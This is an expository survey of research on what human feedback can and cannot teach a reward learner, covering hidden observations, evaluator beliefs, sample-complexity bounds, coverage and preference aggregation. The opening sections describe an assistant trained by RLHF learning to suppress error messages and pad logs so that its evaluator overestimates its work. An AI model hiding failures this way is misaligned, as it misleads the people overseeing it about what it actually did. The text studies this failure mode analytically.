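Not trying to install the package is worth 0. If the assistant tries, fails and suppresses the error, the log looks the same as if it had never tried. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that such a log hides a failure, she values it at 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7, which is much better than the −5 of a visible error. Standard RLHF treats her answers as if she had seen everything, so it trains the assistant to suppress errors. If she put the chance at 90%, she would value the log at −6.3, and suppressing the error would score worse than showing it.

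Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The trained policy makes the evaluator overestimate its results by more, on average, than the best policy does, and she rates it higher. The definition concerns only the effect on her beliefs, not whether the system intends it.

Lang and colleagues call the other failure overjustification, in which the policy reduces how much the evaluator underestimates its return but lowers the true return. In their example, a successful installation produces no message by default, so a suspicious evaluator assumes that the assistant skipped it. The assistant learns to produce a long log that she would rather not read. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting showing the supervisor how much work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

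They prove that these two failures cover all the cases, provided that the same events always produce the same record. Suppose the evaluator judges one policy best when it is not, and fails to recognize another that is. The first policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

One might hope to avoid all this by telling the learner exactly what the evaluator believes on seeing each record. That helps, but even with unlimited comparisons the learner can narrow the return function only to

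G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c is harmless. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whichever record she sees. The operator Γ adds up discounted rewards along a path, and its image, im Γ, contains every change to the returns that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets the ambiguity.

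In the installation example, a success leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Under the evaluator's true values, a success is worth 6 with errors visible and 4 with errors suppressed, so if she considers both equally likely, she values this log at (6 + 4) / 2 = 5. She would also value it at 5 if a success were worth 2 with errors visible and 8 with errors suppressed. The change G′ is −4 with errors visible and +4 with errors suppressed, which averages to zero, so all her answers would be the same. But a system that learned these altered values would suppress errors whenever the chance of success was above about 47%, which is never best under the true values. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity affects which policy is best.

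The ambiguity is sometimes absent, as in the long-log example, where the evaluator's comparisons determine the return function up to a constant. Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of the two examples, with an evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, but a learner that took the beliefs into account found it in three of the four. In one of those three, the theory still left some ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success to luck.

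### Modelling what evaluators believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes evaluators' beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", because evaluators don't have a probability in mind for every possible course of events on a computer, and developers couldn't write such a belief down. The example comes from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved of it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. With information about what these people believed, a learning algorithm could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to the hand's actual position.

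In this model, the evaluator's rating of a record o and the true return of a course of events ξ use the same values R(f) for each feature f:

rating(o) = Σ ε(o, f) · R(f)

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, f) · R(f)

Here ε(o, f) is how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present, and λ(ξ, f) is how strongly it is actually present. The learner solves for R from the ratings and ε, then applies R to what actually happened.

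Solving for R requires enough variety in the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose a code reviewer believes that every tidy program is correct and every untidy one is faulty. Her ratings then reveal the combined value of tidiness and correctness, but not the value of each. A single tidy program that she knows to be faulty would separate them. In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believes occur.

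Developers don't know which features an evaluator thinks in, either. Lang and Forré show that developers don't need an exact model, only one that can represent every set of returns and ratings the true model allows and that leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but don't try this in their paper, which is theoretical. The two requirements are also in tension, because a model with more features is more likely to include the evaluator's own but needs more varied beliefs to determine all their values.

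### What was the person choosing between?

People can also overlook the alternatives to what they chose. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, and never notices a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

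Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route she had considered. A robot then inferred her reward from that route and its assumption about which routes she had considered. The researchers compared this robot's performance with that of a robot that knew which routes she had actually considered, so a negative number in the table means that the wrong assumption happened to help.

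| Where the best route was | Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Smaller | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Larger | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | Larger | 0.228 |
| Only in the robot's set | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes did not change what the robot did. The last average is high because of a few very large losses, the worst of them 24.7. These occur when the person has considered only bad routes and chooses the least bad. The robot wrongly assumes that she also considered several shorter routes with less lava, and it leaves out the even worse route that she rejected. Her choice is then the longest route in the robot's set and the one with the most lava, so the robot infers that she likes lava and long walks, when in fact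 she dislikes both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of alternatives when in doubt. This makes such reversals rarer but cannot prevent them all. The robot in the supermarket assumed the larger set and still inferred the opposite of the shopper's tastes.

A learner can also be wrong about what a judgement refers to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a task that resembles going to concerts. Each day that someone waits, there is a 10% chance to buy a ticket. Buying it costs 1, the concert the next day is worth 10, and then the waiting starts again. The best policy earns an average of 0.75 per day. But if people's comparisons reflect how promising a situation is, and the learner interprets them as immediate reward, it learns that buying a ticket is nearly as good as a concert. The policy that maximises this learned reward keeps buying tickets and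 never goes to a concert, so it averages −1 per day. The paper proves that this happens even with unlimited comparisons.

### How accurate does the human model have to be?

Every model of human choice will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues study this question for learning from demonstrations. They measure error in the human model by the KL divergence between how people act and how the learner assumes they act, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters θ. To isolate the effect of errors in the human model, they assume that a learner with the correct model would find the true reward.

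The first result is discouraging. For any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that tolerance of the assumed model in every situation and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data. Yet the learner's squared error about that person's values is more than half the largest possible.

Hong and colleagues construct such a person for a task in which people pick a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. Suppose the learner sees somebody pick 0.7 and infers a fairly high θ. Her θ is actually almost 0, but people with such a low θ have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to pick a number within a tiny interval around 0.7. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the quirk affects roughly one pick in a thousand,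 so the assumed model is almost perfect. Yet the quirk caused the only pick the learner saw. As Hong and colleagues say, this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to be exactly where the data fall.

They also prove a more encouraging result:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · D(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter. This holds if behaviour responds smoothly to the reward, in a technical sense called strong log-concavity, with c measuring how strongly. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further must never make them choose vanilla more often. Many plausible biases meet the condition, but Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

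The guarantee can also be too weak to use. For a person who is more short-sighted than the learner assumes, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ the assumed and true discount factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.9, this comes to 720. A divergence that large would allow the person to behave in almost any way.

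The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In grid worlds and a game of landing a spacecraft, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning to play. Small errors in the learner's model of these people came with small errors in the reward it inferred. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing the landing game. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they were good pilots was wrong about where they were trying to land. The error fell steadily as the learner's model was shifted from an expert pilot towards an imitation of the real players. However, the learner had to infer only one number in each of these experiments, such as the position of the landing pad. A reward model for language has a vast number of parameters, and a wrong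 human model can distort it in many more ways.

Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity to begin with, small enough errors in the learner's model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return function. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who acts on a reward close to the true one, for example because she is slightly mistaken about the task. It finds that the learned reward does about as well in new environments as the expert would, apart from the usual statistical error. This is reassuring if the goal is a system as good as the expert, but the system also inherits her mistake.

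### People who are still learning what they want

Most of this work treats a person's errors as fixed, but people also learn what they like by trying things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer, such as a film recommendation service, that watches a user try different genres before she settles on thrillers. The observer sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed each film.

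Suppose first that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning only that her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then predict her best option well by assuming that it is whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than hers. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to learn the rest of her preferences. A user who watches only thrillers might like all genres equally or dislike all the others, so if the service runs out of thrillers, it has no basis for choosing what to offer.

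The observer can learn more if the user's choices follow Boltzmann rationality and her estimates of her own rewards gradually approach their true values. The observer can then infer the difference in reward between two genres from how often she has chosen each, as it could for any noisily rational demonstrator.

Suppose her consistency, κ, is 1 and thrillers are really worth 1 more to her than comedies, but she chooses between them at random for the first 100 films. The observer's estimate of the difference is about 0.89 after 1,000 films and about 0.99 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks towards zero for any number of options, and also in tasks with many situations, as long as the user's own errors shrink fast enough. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a method exists with a similar guarantee for predicting her choices, which would also guarantee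 good recommendations.

The Boltzmann result holds only if the user keeps choosing comedies 27% of the time indefinitely, even after she has learned that she prefers thrillers. Real people probably fall between the two models. As they get better at choosing, their choices provide less evidence about the options they reject.

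## How much can a limited number of noisy answers settle?

Suppose now that the learner has the right model of how people answer, and that unlimited answers would settle the question. Developers can still collect only a limited number of answers, and some will be wrong. Information theory gives lower bounds on how many answers any learning method needs.

### Bits per answer

Take an annotator who picks the better of two replies with probability p, whichever of the two it is. The capacity of each answer is

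C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p

| How often the answer is right | Bits per answer, at most | Answers per bit, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 | about 3,500 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

When p is near 50%, the capacity is about 2.9e² bits, where e = p − 0.5. Halving e therefore cuts the capacity to about a quarter. One answer from someone who is right 90% of the time can carry about as much information as 18 answers from someone who is right 60% of the time.

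Developers seldom know p, but they can roughly estimate it from how often annotators agree. If all annotators are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Casper and colleagues report agreement rates from 63% to 77%, which would then correspond to accuracies of about 75% to 87%, or 0.2 to 0.43 bits per answer. These estimates are probably too high, because annotators who make the same mistakes agree even when they are wrong.

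### Telling two rewards apart

Suppose two reward functions disagree only about whether people want to hear about an embarrassing mistake the assistant has found, and 1% of requests involve such a mistake. When annotators compare replies to one of these requests, they pick the reply that is better under the true reward 60% of the time. Let a = 0.01 be the share of such requests, and let e = 0.1 be the annotators' lean toward the better reply, measured above 50%.

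A method named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam shows how many comparisons it takes to find out which reward is true. Let P and Q be the probability distributions of the full set of answers under the two rewards, and suppose that both rewards are equally likely at the outset. The best anyone can do is name the reward under which the recorded answers are more probable. This fails with probability

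½ Σ min(P(x), Q(x))

where the sum runs over every set of answers x that could have come back. The more the two distributions overlap, the more often the learner errs. Two standard inequalities, Cauchy–Schwarz and Jensen's, relate the overlap to the KL divergence:

Σ min(P, Q) ≥ ½ (Σ √(P·Q))² ≥ ½ exp(−D(P ‖ Q))

The chance of error is therefore at least ¼ exp(−D), with D calculated using natural logarithms. A method that nearly always found the right policy would also identify the true reward, so the same limit applies to choosing a policy.

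KL divergence adds up over independent answers, and a comparison about any of the other 99% of requests adds nothing. For n comparisons drawn at random,

D = n · a · 2e · ln((1 + 2e) / (1 − 2e)) ≈ 8 · n · a · e²

In the example, each comparison adds 0.00081 on average. Reducing the chance of error to 5% requires ¼ exp(−0.00081n) ≤ 0.05, so at least 1,985 comparisons are needed. The actual requirement is higher. The best procedure, a majority vote among the relevant answers, needs about 67 of them, and collecting that many takes about 6,700 random comparisons.

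Both numbers grow in proportion to 1/(a · e²), which is 10,000 here. If the cases are ten times rarer, the majority vote needs about 67,000 comparisons. If the lean is ten times weaker, so that annotators are right 51% of the time, it needs about 680,000. Getting 1% of requests wrong does little harm on average if each error is minor, but the rare requests might be the ones about drug doses, where an error could be serious.

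A learner that can choose its comparisons does much better, but only in one respect. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound for such learners under the Bradley–Terry model:

expected number of answers ≥ T · ln(1 / (2.4δ))

Here δ is the allowed chance of error, and 1/T is the KL divergence per answer that the best mix of questions guarantees against the alternative reward hardest to rule out. If the learner asks only about the embarrassing mistakes, the alternative hardest to rule out is that people lean very slightly the other way. The divergence between a 60% preference and an even split is 0.02 per answer, so the learner needs at least 105 answers on average for a 5% chance of error. Choosing questions well removes the factor 1/a but not 1/e².

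### When more answers do not help

All these counts assume that annotators pick the higher-reward option more than half the time. If they choose at random under either reward, P and Q are identical, D is zero, and the learner is wrong half the time no matter how many answers it gets.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* has a model that covers both weak and empty answers. It sets the log-odds of choosing one reply over another to

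η + β · Δ

where Δ is the difference in reward on careful reflection, β is how much attention the annotator pays, and η is any habit that has nothing to do with the reward, such as picking the reply on the left. If η is zero, telling Δ = δ from Δ = −δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) answers when attention is low. With a tenth of the attention, developers need a hundred times as many answers. With no attention at all, answers split evenly and are as unpredictable as coin flips, but they contain no information about the reward.

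Misleading answers are worse than uninformative ones. Suppose annotators pick the worse reply 60% of the time, perhaps because praise is pleasant to read. A learner that assumes they are usually right will be wrong about 95% of the time after 67 relevant answers, and almost always after a few hundred. If the direction of the bias were known, the learner could reverse the answers, since an annotator who is right 40% of the time provides as many bits as one who is right 60% of the time. But the comparisons alone do not show whether annotators usually pick the better reply or the worse one.

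Developers can try to model the errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates how likely each recorded preference is to be the reverse of the true one. If its model of these reversals is right, training on the corrupted data has the same optimum as training on clean data. The paper also guarantees that its estimates converge quickly, but the guarantee assumes that training starts with an accurate reward model or policy, which is what developers wanted the data to produce.

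Uneven attention can mislead a learner even when the majority is right about every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three replies worth 2, 1 and 0. People choose the best over the middle one 60% of the time, the best over the worst 60% of the time, and the middle one over the worst 88% of the time, because the flaw in the worst reply is easy to see only in that last comparison. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks the middle reply first, because its large win over the worst reply raises its score. Unlimited data would not change this ranking. The paper also finds cyclic patterns beyond what chance would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. Uneven attention would explain these patterns, but so would people weighing different qualities in different comparisons.

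Some systematic distortions cancel out. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study numerical ratings that combine a reply's merit with an arbitrary effect of the prompt. This effect cancels out of the difference between two replies to the same prompt, as the added constant does in comparisons. A model fitted to the raw ratings can retain an error from this effect no matter how many ratings it gets, while one fitted to differences does not. But differences can be noisier than ratings, and Lee and colleagues find that neither approach is always better.

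### A claim of exponential cost

The working paper *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) makes a much more pessimistic claim about rare cases with bad feedback. It states that if feedback has a bias of strength ε in a share α of cases, any learner needs a number of samples exponential in n · α · ε² to tell two possible rewards apart. A learner with a "calibration oracle" that identifies these cases would need only about 1/(αε²) queries.

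The paper's own formulas do not support this contrast. With a and e for α and ε, its lower bound is

regret ≥ (γ/4) · exp(−n · a · κ), where κ ≈ 8e²

and γ is at most the regret from acting on the wrong reward. This is the Le Cam bound again. The exponential describes how fast the minimum regret falls as answers accumulate, which is good news for the learner. To bring the bound down to a target η, the number of comparisons has to reach

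n = ln(γ / 4η) / (a · κ)

which grows as 1/(a · e²). For a = 0.01, e = 0.1 and a target of 5% of γ, that is 1,985 comparisons. The paper's formula for a learner with the oracle is ln(γ/η) / (2ae²), or about 15,000. The supposed barrier is thus lower than the cost of the proposed way around it.

The oracle would still save work, because a person would need to answer only about 150 of the 15,000 cases. The learner looks at the rest and sets them aside. This saves a factor of 1/a, the same as any learner gains by asking about the right cases.

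For the upper bound to hold, the oracle must also reveal the direction of the bias, as well as where the feedback is unreliable. The proof assumes that each answer about a problem case leans one way or the other depending on which reward is true, and that the learner knows which lean goes with which reward. Such feedback is weakly informative, but feedback may carry no information if the direction of its bias is unknown. Suppose the two replies in a case are a warning and plain praise. If the warning is better and annotators lean the right way, they choose it 60% of the time. If plain praise is better and annotators lean the wrong way, they also choose the warning 60% of the time. The answers have the same distribution in both worlds, so D is zero and the learner can only guess, even if the oracle has flagged the case as unreliable.

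Gaikwad suggests ways to estimate the quantities in these formulas and to test the predictions, but reports no experimental results.

### Many possible values

With more than two candidates, the usual tool is an inequality due to the information theorist Robert Fano. Suppose a person's values are one of M equally likely possibilities, J. The learner sees some feedback Y and makes a guess. The argument has three steps:

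1. At the start the learner's uncertainty is log₂ M bits. The feedback reduces it to log₂ M − I(J; Y).
2. Suppose someone then told the learner whether its guess was right. This would supply at most 1 more bit. If the guess was right, no uncertainty would be left, and if it was wrong, at most log₂ M bits would be left.
3. It follows that log₂ M − I(J; Y) ≤ 1 + P(error) · log₂ M.

Rearranging gives

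P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(J; Y) + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possible values, log₂ M is 10. A single yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit, so the chance of error is at least 1 − 2/10, or 80%.

Naming the right value at least 90% of the time requires at least 8 bits of information. Getting that much takes at least 16 answers that are right 90% of the time, or at least 276 that are right 60% of the time. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible values, so doubling that number adds just under 1 bit.

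*The Alignment Bottleneck* applies Fano's inequality to human feedback and reaches a striking conclusion. If acting on the wrong value costs at least L, the average loss satisfies

loss ≥ L · (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

where C is the capacity, in bits, of the channel from what a person wants to the answer they give. The number of examples in the dataset does not appear in the formula. The paper concludes that more labels alone cannot get past this floor, and suggests that it may help explain why systems trained on feedback go on flattering their users.

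The size of the dataset does not affect the result because of how the paper sets up the task. Each case has its own newly drawn target, and the learner receives one answer about it before acting. Suppose each applicant wants one of 1,024 things, regardless of what others want, and can press one button to express it. Data from a million earlier applicants can teach the assistant what the buttons usually mean, but not which thing the next applicant wants. This setup describes some situations well, such as a service guessing a new user's taste from one click.

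It does not describe developers who ask many questions about the same values, because information about a fixed value accumulates. With n answers providing up to n · C bits, the floor falls as n grows. If every answer is correct and supplies a full bit, the numbers for 1,024 values are as follows.

| Answers about one fixed value | Fano's floor on the error | Lowest achievable error |
|---|---|---|
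| 1 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 40% | 96.9% |
| 9 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

Fano's inequality is simple and general, but often loose. With 1,024 equally likely values, its lower bound on the probability of error falls to zero after nine noiseless yes-or-no answers. Those answers still can't identify the value, because they can at best narrow the 1,024 possibilities to two.

Counting bits can also understate the number of comparisons needed, because it ignores repetition. Ten replies can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so identifying the right order takes 21.8 bits, or at least 22 comparisons even if every answer is correct. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that for K replies, the number needed grows as K² log K when pairs are chosen at random, compared with K log K when they are chosen well. The learner can be sure of the order only after seeing each of the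 nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking compared directly. Random selection from the 45 possible pairs takes about 127 comparisons on average to include all nine. Most of the other comparisons only confirm what the learner could have worked out. Choosing pairs well requires seeing each answer before asking the next question, which developers can't do when they order labels in large batches.

### Coverage

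For language models, the policy that wrote the replies largely determines which comparisons people make. Coverage describes how well the collected data represents the behaviour that the trained policy will show. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, use a simple measure:

C = max π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

where π* is the best policy, π₀ is the policy that produced the data, and the maximum runs over all prompts and replies. Despite the name, a high value of this coefficient means poor coverage. If the best policy sends a particular warning 90% of the time and the starting model writes it 1% of the time, C is at least 90. Of 1,000 replies from the starting model, about ten will contain the warning, and most comparisons will be about something else.

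Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, provided an early reference point for what coverage does to preference learning. They assume Bradley–Terry choices and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features of a reply, such as its length or whether it contains a warning. Their coverage measure Λ is large when the best policy's replies have features that the comparisons rarely tested. They prove a minimax lower bound, meaning that every learning method does at least this badly in some case the assumptions allow:

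regret ≥ c · Λ · √(d/n)

Here c is a constant and n is the number of comparisons. The result requires the number of features to be more than six, Λ to be at least 2, and n to be large enough relative to dΛ².

The square root follows from Le Cam's argument. Suppose there are only two replies, and one of them is better by δ, but the learner does not know which. Under the Bradley–Terry model, n comparisons give a KL divergence of at most nδ²/2 between the two possibilities, so

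regret ≥ (δ/4) · exp(−nδ²/2)

If δ is very large, a few answers are enough to identify the better reply, and if δ is very small, choosing the wrong one hardly matters. A difference of 1/√n is hard to detect from n comparisons but still large enough for a wrong choice to matter, and it makes the bound about 0.15/√n. Halving the worst-case regret therefore takes four times as many comparisons. If the relevant pair appears in only one of every C comparisons, n/C replaces n and the regret grows to the order of √(C/n).

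A learner can choose a bad reply even when the comparisons cover the best one well. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible replies in which the usual method, fitting the most probable reward and choosing the reply with the highest score, has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons. The method fails because a reply that people rarely compared can get a high score by luck. A pessimistic method, which marks down such replies, matches the lower bound up to constants.

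### Fixed datasets and fresh comparisons

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a sharper result for datasets that developers collect once and never extend. They assume Bradley–Terry choices, a single prompt with d possible replies, and pairs drawn independently from the starting model. For any method, some target policy π* then leaves an expected error of

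E[D(π* ‖ π̂)] ≥ c · min(C/n, 1/d²)

where π̂ is the learned policy. The coverage coefficient C here compares how much the features of replies vary under the target policy and under the policy that supplies the data, and takes the worst case over all policies within a distance R of the target. It can be as large as about exp(R), which is 22,000 for R = 10. The hard cases in the proof have a target that uses all replies about equally and a starting model that almost never writes some of them.

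The alternative is to collect comparisons in rounds, each time from the latest version of the policy. As the policy improves, it writes more of the replies that matter, and the next round of comparisons is more informative. Kim and colleagues show that if the rewards are bounded, bringing the error in the policy's parameters down to ε takes on the order of

- C/ε² comparisons with a fixed dataset
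- the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε) comparisons with fresh data in each round

Ignoring constants and smaller factors, this is 2.2 million comparisons against about 100,000 for R = 10, C = 22,000 and ε = 0.1. Kim and colleagues call the difference exponential, which is true only of the factor that multiplies C. Once ε is small enough, ten times the precision still requires a hundred times as many fresh comparisons.

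Fresh data does not remove the initial delay caused by poor coverage either. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that any learner that starts by sampling from the model may need about as many samples as the coverage coefficient before it learns anything useful, because people cannot choose a reply the model has never generated. The analysis also assumes that the source of the fresh answers is right about what people want. In practice the source is often another AI model, and the policy then converges to that model's preferences.

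### How much the goal changes the count

Ji and colleagues ask how much data it takes to do well by the standard RLHF objective, which includes the penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. Their data consists of noisy numerical rewards, not comparisons, for S prompts with A possible replies each. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the lowest worst-case regret is

- √(SAC/n) if the penalty is weak
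- SAC/(βn) if β is above roughly √(SAC/n)

With a strong penalty, four times as much data cuts the regret to a quarter instead of a half. The penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward, so a small error in the reward causes a much smaller loss.

The learner needs less data partly because its goal is less ambitious. Regret is now measured against the best policy under the penalty, and the penalty keeps that policy near the starting model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that policy can make a reply at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the starting model does. With β = 1, a warning that the starting model writes 1% of the time would appear at most 2.7% of the time, however much people wanted it.

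*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses this limit to show that the number of comparisons needed to reach a regret of ε under the penalty also grows only as 1/ε, even if the learner is not pessimistic. But as Ji and colleagues note, without pessimism the bound in this analysis includes a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β and is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Developers who only want to rank replies correctly can tolerate some error in the learned reward, because an error changes the ranking of two replies only if it exceeds the difference in their rewards. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), building on Pukdee and colleagues, identifies two quantities that determine how much data this takes: the margin, which is the difference in reward between the replies to be ranked, and how well the comparisons connect the replies. If people compare each of 100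 replies only with its neighbours in a chain, the errors accumulate along the chain. With independent errors of equal size at each link, the estimated difference between the two ends is about ten times as uncertain as the difference between neighbours.

Large margins can make learning fast. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, for a fixed class of possible rewards and under certain conditions, the expected regret without a penalty falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The number needed to reach a regret of ε is then proportional to ln(1/ε), far fewer than the 1/ε² implied by the minimax bounds for large n.

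Both results are correct because only the minimax bound allows the hardest reward to change with n, so that some pair of replies is always just close enough to confuse the learner. With a fixed class, the differences between replies stay the same as the data grows, and eventually the learner almost never picks the wrong one. In the embarrassing-mistakes example, the majority vote's chance of error also falls exponentially, but at a rate of only about 2ae², or 0.0002 per comparison. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would see about ten relevant answers and would still often be wrong.

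## What changes when there are many values and many people?

Fitting a single reward function to many people's answers creates new gaps in what the data can reveal. People may also disagree even when everyone has all the information, which is a different kind of problem.

### What pooled votes hide

Suppose 100 people choose between two ways an assistant could behave, A and B. For 60 of them, A is better by 1. For the other 40, A is worse by 1 in the first case and by 10 in the second. If everyone votes for the option they prefer, A wins 60 to 40 in both cases. But the total effect of choosing A over B is 60 − 40 = +20 in the first case and 60 − 400 = −340 in the second.

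As with a single person, mistakes give some information about how strongly people prefer one option. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, A gets 55% of the answers in the first case and 44% in the second. However, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research that treats feedback as a kind of voting, that two populations can produce identical pooled answers and still differ in total reward. This can happen whenever the probability of a choice is not proportional to the difference in reward. Here is an example with Bradley–Terry choices.

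| Population of 100 | Answers for A | Total effect of A | People who answer the same way twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 0.29 | 57% | +29 | 51% |
| 60 gain 3 and 40 lose 10 | 57% | −220 | 95% |

If each person answers once, the two populations look the same even with unlimited people. Halpern and colleagues study the case where each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and η measures how consistently people choose. They report that for large η, any method that sees one anonymous comparison per person can end up with a policy whose average reward is only about 2/η of the best possible. The reply that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks first can do worse, with as little as 1/η of the best average. These fractions shrink as η grows because more consistent choices reveal less about how much people care.

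### Asking the same person again

The last column of the table shows what a second answer adds. People in the first population are nearly indifferent and often contradict themselves, while those in the second almost never contradict themselves.

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many answers each person must give about the same pair and task before a learner can rank options by average reward. The number grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward between two options. They prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

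The obvious method needs far more, on the order of 1/Δ² answers per person. It estimates each person's difference in reward, cuts off estimates outside the possible range, and averages the rest. Cutting off the high estimates but not the low ones makes strong preferences look weaker than they are, and averaging over more people does not remove this bias. A better estimate for a person who picks A in W of d answers is

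(1/β)(H(W) − H(d − W)), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k

and β is the person's consistency. The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially with d. If β is 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is at most about 0.009 after ten answers and 0.0002 after twenty. Another of their methods asks most people only a few times and a few people many times, so the average number of answers per person stays constant however small Δ is.

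Existing datasets rarely contain such repetition. Aiyer and Shao note that a 2024 dataset from LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their analysis also assumes that a person's answers are independent, but someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, and the second answer then adds no information. The strength of strong preferences is also hard to measure, because people rarely choose against them. A person who loses 10 from A would pick it by mistake about once in 22,000 questions, so no realistic number of repetitions could distinguish a loss of 10 from a loss of 20.

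People don't always have to answer the same question twice. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, when rewards are weighted sums of known features and some further conditions hold, two comparisons from each person are enough to determine how different kinds of preference are distributed across the population.

### Reward models that overrule everyone

If a reward model can give every reply its own score, a Bradley–Terry fit to people's pooled comparisons ranks replies by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative. This is the voting rule called the Borda count. It favours replies that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. If everyone prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply gets a higher score.

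But real reward models compute scores from features that replies share. In 2024, Luise Ge and others showed that this can violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, using a simplified version of Ge et al.'s example.

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of two features. Two of three annotators value both features equally, while the third dislikes the first feature and ignores the second. All three compare replies with feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority ranks the replies in that order, and the third annotator ranks them in reverse. The best Bradley–Terry fit spaces the three rewards evenly, which requires zero weight on the second feature. The fitted reward is about 0.47 times the first feature.

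All three annotators prefer a reply with features (−0.01, 0.02) to the reply at (0, 0), but the fitted reward ranks it lower. Adding this reply to the data, along with near-copies of the other two, barely changes the fit, because the disputed comparisons involve much larger differences in features and so determine the weights. The mistake matters little here because the two replies are almost identical. The theorem proves that such violations can occur, but does not show how common or serious they are.

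A more flexible reward model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters are suitably bounded. They also show that better data can restore unanimity for weighted sums, assuming that the compared replies differ equally often in every direction of feature space and always by the same distance. Even then, the reward can contradict a majority.

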